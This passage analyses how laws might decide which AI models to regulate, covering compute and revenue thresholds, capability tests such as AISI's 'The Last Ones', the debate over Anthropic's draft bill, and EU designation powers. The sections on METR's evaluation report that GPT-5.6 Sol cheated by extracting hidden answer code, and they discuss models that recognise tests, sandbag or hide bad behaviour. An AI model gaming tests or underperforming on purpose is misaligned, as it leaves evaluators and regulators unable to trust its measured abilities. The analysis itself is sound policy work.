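| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore offset about two years of progress at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one. Chips also get cheaper. If the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.4 a year and efficiency improved at the slower rate, an ability that cost $140 million to train would cost about $1.9 million three years later.

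The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, performance that first required 10^26 operations would require between 6.8 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 three years later, a 25-fold range. The paper measured how well models predict text rather than whether they have dangerous skills, and its data ended before most of the recent work on reinforcement learning.

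It is doubtful that algorithmic progress has a single rate. In experiments with small models, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could reproduce only a small part of the estimated gains. They concluded that much of the improvement appears only at large scale. If they are right, small developers have gained less from better methods than average estimates imply, and it may take them somewhat longer to build dangerous models below a compute threshold. Either way, lawmakers can't write a schedule of future thresholds into a statute and expect it to track a fixed level of danger.

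Distillation produces a larger gap between compute and ability than the average figures suggest. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up some of the teacher's skill for much less computing. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if a 400-billion-parameter teacher wrote every one of those tokens and the regulator included that work as synthetic data, the total would be only 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the EU's line. A threshold could catch this student only by including the teacher's own training. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 instead covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

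Developers can also use more compute when the model answers. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much to reason through 100,000 tokens before it replies. With the longer reasoning, it may solve problems it otherwise couldn't, but its training compute is still 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Whether lawmakers should lower a compute threshold depends on what they want it to pick out. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as developers need less compute to produce that ability. If they want to cover only the few most advanced models, whose dangers nobody yet understands, it has to rise as the leading developers use more compute. A single fixed figure can't serve both aims for long. The FRONTIER Act tells the regulator to take better algorithms into account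 but would let it only raise the figures, which suits the second aim much better than the first.

### Cost floors and company size

A cost floor, such as the $100 million in SB 1047, protects smaller developers when a compute threshold becomes cheap to reach, but it also makes the trigger go out of date faster. If a chip-hour cost $1 instead of $2, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million and fall outside the law. The $100 million floor would then act as a compute threshold of about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, even as better methods reduced the compute needed for any given ability.

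Company revenue is easier to establish than the cost of a single run, because accountants already measure it. SB 53 gives its main duties to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the increase from the original $100 million among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, along with excluding models below the compute line and removing the attorney general's power to adjust definitions. The higher revenue figure was therefore partly a political settlement and shouldn't be read as an estimate of where danger begins.

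The exact form of a size test matters more than it might seem. The table below lists five invented companies, each with constant revenue and AI spending over three years. The retailer earns none of its revenue from AI, and the other four earn all of theirs from it.

| Developer | Largest model (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | SB 53, main duties | FRONTIER Act, large developer | Anthropic's framework |
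| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established lab | 2 × 10^26 | $3bn | $6bn | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Lab with no product yet | 2 × 10^26 | $0 | $1.5bn | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Retailer with an AI team | 1.2 × 10^26 | $50bn | $300m | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Ambitious start-up | 1.2 × 10^26 | $40m | $200m | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Smaller start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $40m | $100m | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

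The lab with no product is the most worrying case. It spends $1.5 billion a year on advanced AI but is exempt from the FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties, which apply only to companies that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. Anthropic's framework covers it because either threshold is enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab that used its models only internally, or stayed in research for years, could remain exempt however capable its models became. If the size test is meant to spare companies that can't afford to comply, requiring both seems a mistake, because a company that can raise $1.5 billion a year can afford an audit.

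Counting only AI revenue avoids covering the retailer just because of its grocery sales, but it adds another definition to argue over. A search engine that shows an AI summary above its advertisements earns money from both, and accountants have no obvious way to divide that revenue between them. Spending on AI is a better guide than revenue to how advanced a company's work is, but a company has some freedom in what it labels as research.

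### Regulating developers instead of models

The laws above mostly test the model and add company size as an extra condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further and regulate the large developer itself. They point out that American law already regulates many financial and insurance companies this way, because risky products in those industries change quickly.

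Ball and Ramakrishnan base their case partly on the weaknesses of model-based triggers. A modern AI system may combine several models with other software, and its abilities depend on that software and on the computing power used to run it. A count of one model's training operations includes neither. A regulator could update the criteria, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be difficult. They also object to the main alternative, regulating how people use AI, because the burden on users can discourage adoption and so affects developers anyway.

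An entity trigger has a practical advantage when a developer changes its models every few weeks, because the regulator doesn't have to decide whether each new version is a separate model or whether a combination of two smaller models crosses the threshold. The regulator can also look at company-wide matters, such as who has access to the weights, how staff use unreleased models, and whether managers listen to their safety team. Many dangerous mistakes could happen before there is a finished model for a model-based trigger to cover.

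An entity trigger leaves out small companies, but small developers can build consequential models. DeepSeek's V3 attracted attention because it performed well for its modest training compute. By the calculation above, an ability that costs $140 million today might cost about $2 million in three years, which a company of twenty people could raise. Distillation further shortens the delay before small companies can afford such abilities. An entity trigger would miss all of these developers unless lawmakers added another provision.

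A reasonable answer is that large developers will usually reach a new ability first. Covering them gives governments and everyone else some time to learn what the ability does and prepare before smaller developers have it too. But that helps only if people use the time, and some dangers don't shrink with preparation. A model that can help design a pathogen could do about as much harm if its developer were the fiftieth to achieve this as if it were the first. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that entity-based regulation should be the only kind, and they set aside narrow systems that perform specific tasks. Their proposal is strongest as a way to oversee unfamiliar dangers at the leading companies, and much weaker as a way to control a known danger that is spreading.

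### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that would serve its own interests at the expense of start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could help the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

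Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and accepted 10^26 as a starting point, but warned that it might miss some powerful models. Its June 2026 framework lowered the figure to 10^25 while proposing much heavier duties, including civil penalties that Quartz (2026) reports would depend on global revenue and increase with repeated violations. Heavier duties would normally call for a higher threshold, but the framework's size conditions make the combination easier to defend because they exclude most of the small companies that a lower compute threshold would wrongly cover.

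On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), says the bill would require developers to test models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo regular outside evaluation. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent disaster involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold for halting a model is separate from the trigger that decides which developers have duties under the bill.

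Sacks objected to the trigger in a post on X headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". He allowed that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post and puts the bill's threshold for frontier models at 10^25 FLOPs. Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, the day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a letter again asking Congress to regulate the industry (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' short news item *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb than their richer rivals. The item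 puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the draft's threshold.

If compute were the only condition, Sacks would be right about start-ups. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the prices assumed above, so they could cross the threshold immediately, not just "eventually". Whether the bill would cover them therefore depends on its size conditions. Baker Botts lists the $500 million and $1 billion conditions as part of the June framework but doesn't state that the draft repeats them. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that the draft does repeat them.

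Those conditions answer most of the objection. Both start-ups in the table above would be exempt, and a company that earns $500 million a year from AI can afford a compliance department. A weaker version of Sacks's point would still hold. If the dollar amounts never change, inflation and growth will gradually bring in more companies, and more of ordinary software firms' revenue will count as AI revenue. The bill may offer little means of correcting this. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill's powers to make further regulations "almost nonexistent" compared with the FRONTIER Act's. If those powers don't include adjusting the figures, only Congress could raise them.

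Sacks's heading also assumes that the threshold should mark the frontier. For a law concerned with particular dangerous abilities, 10^25 may be an updated version of 10^26. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 6 a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 is about as capable as one trained with 10^26 in September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53. At a factor of 3, it matches a 10^26 model from late 2024. On those assumptions, Anthropic's threshold would start at about the same level of ability as California's did when lawmakers chose it, or somewhat lower. This weakens the claim that a threshold a hundred times below the leading models must be too low, though it doesn't prove that models at this level are dangerous.

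The charge of regulatory capture is harder to settle. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei responded in August by saying that regulation's effect on competition depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. People can check this for the trigger, at least. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would want a low compute line with no size conditions, and the June framework includes size conditions. The framework could still favour Anthropic in other ways, for instance by requiring things that Anthropic already does and its large competitors don't.

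People who want stricter regulation mostly criticized other parts of the bill. Ramakrishnan, who had argued for regulating large developers, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to complaints about four issues: overriding state laws, the power to block models, the size of the harm required, and whether the company had learned enough from that summer's incidents. In his reply, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he doesn't list the compute line among the main criticisms.

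Congress had not chosen between these designs by the start of December 2026. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a separate bill in September. Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would add disclosure and audit duties for companies that use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Those duties would depend on how a developer works, which can't be determined from its training compute or revenue.

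## Using capability evaluations as the trigger

A trigger based on a capability evaluation can cover a dangerous model even if its developer spent little on training. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* predicts that such a trigger will stay accurate longer than a compute threshold as training methods improve, but warns that capabilities are far harder to measure than compute.

Someone must make five choices before a test result can trigger regulation. Lawmakers can make each choice in advance or leave it to whoever tests the model. The examples below are for a law about cyberattacks.

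| Step | Choice made in advance (rule) | Choice made in the case (standard) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the dangerous ability | Taking over a company's network without human help | "Serious cyber risk" |
| Choose tasks that stand for it | One named simulated network | Whatever tests the official thinks relevant |
| Draw out the model's best performance | Fixed tools, computing budget and number of attempts | The tester keeps trying until satisfied |
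| Set a pass mark | Three successes in ten attempts | Results that look worrying |
| Decide what an unclear result means | The law covers the model | The official weighs other evidence |

A legislature can probably list the feared abilities itself, because the list changes slowly. Executive Order 14110 named helping non-experts with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests in much the same areas, plus automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

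The second step brings back the problem of proxies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. This test is much closer to the danger than a count of operations, but it is still a proxy, because a real company may have staff who notice the intruder early in the attack.

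The third step affects the score more than an outsider might expect. AISI gave the models a budget of 100 million tokens, and The Decoder reports that performance kept rising up to that limit. The score is therefore a minimum estimate of what the models can do, and an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further with the same model. A law could fix the token budget, but the figure would go out of date as computing became cheaper. It could instead require a minimum effort and let testers go beyond it, which would catch more of the dangerous models but make the outcome harder for developers to predict.

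If a statute sets the threshold at three successes in ten but an official chooses the tasks, tools and budget after seeing the model, the trigger is still mostly a standard.

### What ten attempts can show

Suppose a model fails a test ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance to 5%:

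(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26

A model with a true success rate of about a quarter could therefore fail every attempt. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%, and it falls slowly as the tester adds attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Low success rates matter because an attacker can try again. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing ten tests in a row. Someone who used it in 50 independent attacks would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The 92% figure overstates the danger when a failed attack alerts the victim or leads to an arrest, but many attackers can move on to another target.

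In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had become the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 61% and a lower bound of about 9% on its success rate. The result proves that the model can complete the test, which is the most important thing to know, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the model can do so. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* adds that the 3-in-10 result is only a partial measure because of limits in the test environment.

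A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That is double the earlier success rate, but if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). Partial progress might be better evidence of improvement. In the April tests, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model completed 16. Counting steps provides some information from every failed attempt, though a legislature would find it harder to explain why step 22 is dangerous than why a complete takeover is.

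The pass mark determines how often a model's coverage under the law depends on luck. This table shows the chance that the law covers a model given ten attempts, for three true success rates.

| Pass mark | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 success in 10 | 65% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 3 successes in 10 | 7% | 62% | 95% |
| 5 successes in 10 | 0.2% | 15% | 62% |

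With a pass mark of three, two separate tests of a model whose true rate is 30% would give opposite results nearly half the time. A developer that could run the whole test three times and submit only the most favorable result would have a 76% chance of exempting the model. The law would therefore have to count every attempt, including those the developer made privately.

Lawmakers must also decide what happens when the result is unclear. Suppose they want to cover models with a true success rate above 20%. Three successes in ten attempts don't show whether a model is above or below that threshold. The model would be exempt if the regulator had to prove that its rate was above 20%, but covered if the developer had to prove that it was below. Putting the burden of proof on the developer also gives it a reason to pay for more attempts, whereas putting it on the regulator gives the developer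 a reason to keep the sample small. In this case more attempts would settle the matter, since thirty successes in 100 would put the lower bound at about 22%, above the threshold.

A large developer can afford more attempts. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used 100 million tokens would cost $1,000, and 299 attempts would cost about $300,000. A start-up might struggle to pay that, particularly if it had to repeat the attempts for several dangers.

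### Testing what people can do with a model

If lawmakers fear that a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the most direct test is to see how amateurs perform with one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) did this with harmless tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no instructor. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

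Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If a law covered any model that doubled a novice's chance of success, this result wouldn't show whether the law covered these models.

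Models showed some signs of helping. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without them. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success by a factor of 1.4, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62 and they chose this analysis after seeing the data.

A regulator can't run a trial large enough to give a clear answer for every model before release. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 680 people, more than four times as many as in the trial that Hong and colleagues ran. That trial called for up to 24,000 hours of participants' time, or roughly $600,000 at an assumed $25 an hour, before paying for the laboratory. It ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, when the models were at least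 about half a year old.

It could still run such trials occasionally, to check whether cheaper tests predict real effects. The models in this trial belonged to a generation that beat experts on written biology tests, yet they often gave novices wrong genetic sequences and the wrong materials to order. A trigger based on written tests alone might therefore have exaggerated the danger from novices in mid-2025. The trial doesn't show whether the same is true of newer models or of users with more training.

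### One model, three scores

In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

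GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's capability estimate for the model depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
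| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

If a statute covered models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first method and covered under the other two. Lawmakers could prevent this dispute by writing METR's usual method into the law, but they would have to foresee the problem, and the best method depends on the danger being tested for. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the research, so it makes sense to score the attempt as a failure in a test of research ability. But in a test of hacking ability, breaking into the tester's files might demonstrate the ability the law is meant to regulate.

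METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals. It therefore judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This judgment seems reasonable, but experts reached it by applying a standard, even though the evaluation began with a numerical test.

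Wide intervals don't always matter. METR's interval for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ran from 75 to 350 minutes, but METR still concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. A precise score is much more useful for a model near the threshold.

### How developers apply their own thresholds

OpenAI's framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for several kinds of danger. In February 2026, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated that model as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it placed the model at that level in *Path to Astra*.

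One answer to the fifth step above is precaution, which means adding safeguards when a result is unclear. This works well enough inside a company, which bears the consequences of its own caution and can reverse the decision. A law that covered every model for which someone "cannot rule out" a danger would reach much further. A model that fails a task ten times could still have a 20% success rate, so a regulator that tested very little could apply the law to almost any model. The law would need to state how much testing is enough to rule a danger out.

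Anthropic has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model may help experts a great deal with known weapons without enabling them to create new ones. But no test score can determine where significant help with known methods becomes help with new ones, so someone at Anthropic had to decide.

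These thresholds are written as rules, but developers apply them partly as standards because nobody can yet measure the relevant abilities well. A legislature therefore can't get a clear trigger just by copying the wording.

### Late tests, evasive models and worn-out benchmarks

Testers can't measure a model's abilities until it has had at least some training, which is too late for duties that should apply during training. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a law can still regulate between training and release. Developers can also test partly trained versions and stop training if an ability appears early. These measures address most dangers from public use, but not theft during training, so the duty to secure a training run still needs a trigger that the developer can check beforehand.

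A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it did worse on purpose, the evaluation would miss a capability. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Testers can look for this by reading the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI let METR do, and by comparing test behaviour with records of how the model acts inside the company. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was easy to see, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught worse. But it warned that a future model with a cleaner record might only have learned to hide bad behaviour better, and that outsiders can't check this with an ordinary test before release.

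The developer has reasons to want a low score. Outside testers can help if they are independent of the developer. METR, for example, worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any based on private information. It also says that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A statute could give testers a right of access and a right to report to the regulator.

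Even when developers are honest and testers are skilled, a model's success on a capability test is stronger evidence than its failure. If a model completely takes over a simulated network even once, it has the ability to do so. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester used the wrong tools, stopped too soon or was deceived. Capability tests are therefore better grounds for regulating a model than for exempting it.

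Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. By May 2026 the newer version had completed both of AISI's simulated networks, including an industrial control system that, according to The Decoder, no model had beaten before. This is a serious problem for tracking progress, but less of one for a trigger. If completing The Last Ones was a good reason to attach duties to the first model that managed it, it is still a good reason for the fiftieth. Lawmakers need harder tasks if they want to single out the most dangerous of the models that pass.

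A fixed test can also produce false alarms if developers train on its tasks or on close copies of them, because models would then pass without having the wider ability. Developers could also train a model to fail those particular tasks. Keeping the tasks secret, as with the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, makes both harder, but it also prevents developers from checking in advance whether the law will cover them.

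Finally, somebody has to choose which models to test, because there are far too many to run hundreds of attempts at a 20-hour task on each. A regulator could use compute as a first filter, or require developers to run a short automated test and report the result. Either filter would save most of the work but could miss a small model that is dangerous in one field.

### Amodei's proposal of November 2026

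On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of progress. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) lists the main subjects of the tests as biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.

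Amodei would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He also favours blocking models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This power would be much broader than the one in Anthropic's draft bill, which covered only imminent disasters. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for its proposals, since the company's only federal bill so far had included none of them (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

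The proposal combines rules and standards. A regulator could define the capability levels in advance with named tests and pass marks, but it would have to judge case by case whether a company's safeguards "match" those capabilities and whether a risk is acceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That process would make the regulator explain its decisions, but it wouldn't let developers know them in advance.

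The speed limit has a similar structure. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The length of the wait is a rule, but the text quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) applies it to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", which is a standard. AISI's results for Mythos Preview show why that standard is hard to apply. The earlier version succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six of ten. The newer version may have been significantly better, but 20 attempts are too few to establish it.

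Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides what counts as safety work and that outsiders can't confirm the wait. An embedded evaluator could check both the exemptions and the wait, so that part of the proposal matters more than it may first appear.

Some critics think the proposal gives officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, called the regulator a single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expected established companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Whether the rules would keep newcomers out depends on details such as who pays for the tests.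 A start-up whose model falls well below the capability levels would lose little if the government paid, but a good deal if it had to pay itself. The concern about officials' power is harder to answer, because they could cite "unacceptable risk" to block a model for almost any reason unless courts can review the decision.

Others think the proposal would stop too little. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Westover (2026) criticises plans that require a company to convince auditors that a model is safe. He writes that nobody yet knows how to make a sound argument that a very capable model is safe, so auditors would rely on unprincipled judgments while under great pressure to approve. They could end up officially approving dangerous development. He also argues that waiting for a dangerous model is like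 planning to brake at the edge of a cliff.

Lawmakers could act earlier by setting the trigger well below the dangerous capability level. If safeguards take eight months to build and models' time horizons double every four months, the trigger should be a quarter of the dangerous time horizon. But METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual method is 5 to 40 hours, which spans three doublings, or a year of progress at that rate. That uncertainty is larger than the two-doubling safety margin, so a cautious regulator would have to act on the upper end of the interval and accept more false alarms.

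Westover would prefer limits that don't depend on anyone's assessment of a model, such as a six-month wait before using any new model for AI research, or a cap on the computing power companies use for that research. Lifland, from the same group, also favours caps, but supports giving the government power to block models. He thinks the current state of the science makes disputed judgments unavoidable, but that it is still better for officials to make them than for companies to judge their own products. Caps and fixed waits would be much easier to enforce than a capability threshold, but they would slow down a company with excellent safeguards as much as one with none. Westover accepts that even case-by-case blocking might hold models back for too long, delaying their benefits or letting an adversary get ahead.

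## Giving a regulator power to decide case by case

A regulator with the power to decide case by case can apply the rules to a model that meets no published threshold. The EU's AI Act grants this power. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 gives a comparable decision to the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, and keeps the test secret.

### Designation under the EU's AI Act

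A general-purpose model can enter the law's systemic-risk category in two ways, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. It qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a general-purpose model this way at any level of training compute.

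The law already covers a model below the threshold if it has high-impact capabilities, so its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks rather than wait for a decision. But the developer has an incentive to conclude that the model lacks those capabilities, and designation lets the Commission correct that conclusion.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, part of the Act's explanatory text, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The bar therefore rises as the leading models improve. A model that could help design a pathogen today might be far behind the leading models in three years but just as dangerous. The Commission would then have to rely on the model's impact, which the recital ties to its reach in the EU market. That reach may be small if the model has few users.

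The Commission makes an overall assessment using seven criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. They include the number of parameters, the training data, test results, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and individuals use it. The Act has no formula for combining them. Suppose one model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, has middling test scores and serves 40 million people in the EU. Another took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, has 3,000 users, and can write software unattended for hours almost as well as the leading models. An official who cares most about reach would designate the first model, while one who cares most about autonomy would designate the second, and the Act permits either choice.

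Officials could make these decisions more predictable without changing the law. The European Commission (2025) published six expert reports on assessing general-purpose models, including a framework for sorting the models into categories. If the Commission adopted such a framework and followed it consistently, developers could look up the likely decision in advance, and the standard would become largely a rule by Kaplow's test.

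The Commission can open a case itself or act on a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. To issue an alert, the panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. A simple majority of the panel's members must also vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

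The panel can therefore raise an alert about a dangerous model that is far behind the frontier. The Commission may then investigate, but it can designate the model only under the Annex XIII criteria. Article 90 does not require it to explain a decision not to act.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the Commission designates its model, and it must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong can't use this procedure and would have to go to the EU's courts. If the leading models' time horizons double every four months, they will nearly triple during the six-month wait, and a model that matched the frontier when the Commission designated it may no longer do so.

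### Has the Commission used the power?

The European Commission has apparently not designated any model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, since there is no reliable public report of it doing so. The EU AI Act also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but no such list seems to have appeared by December 2026.

It is too early to conclude much from this, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set, on safety, security and outside evaluations, reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies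 that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission also convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

The Commission designates companies much more readily when the law sets a numerical threshold. In 2026 it classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after the service reported more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026) puts the total of such designations at 28. Officials did have to decide that a chatbot able to search the web counts as a search engine, but the designation rested mostly on a figure the company reported. To designate a small AI model, officials have to assemble the evidence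 and justify the decision themselves.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells several agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Koonin, in a paper on AI regulation, describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had withdrawn.

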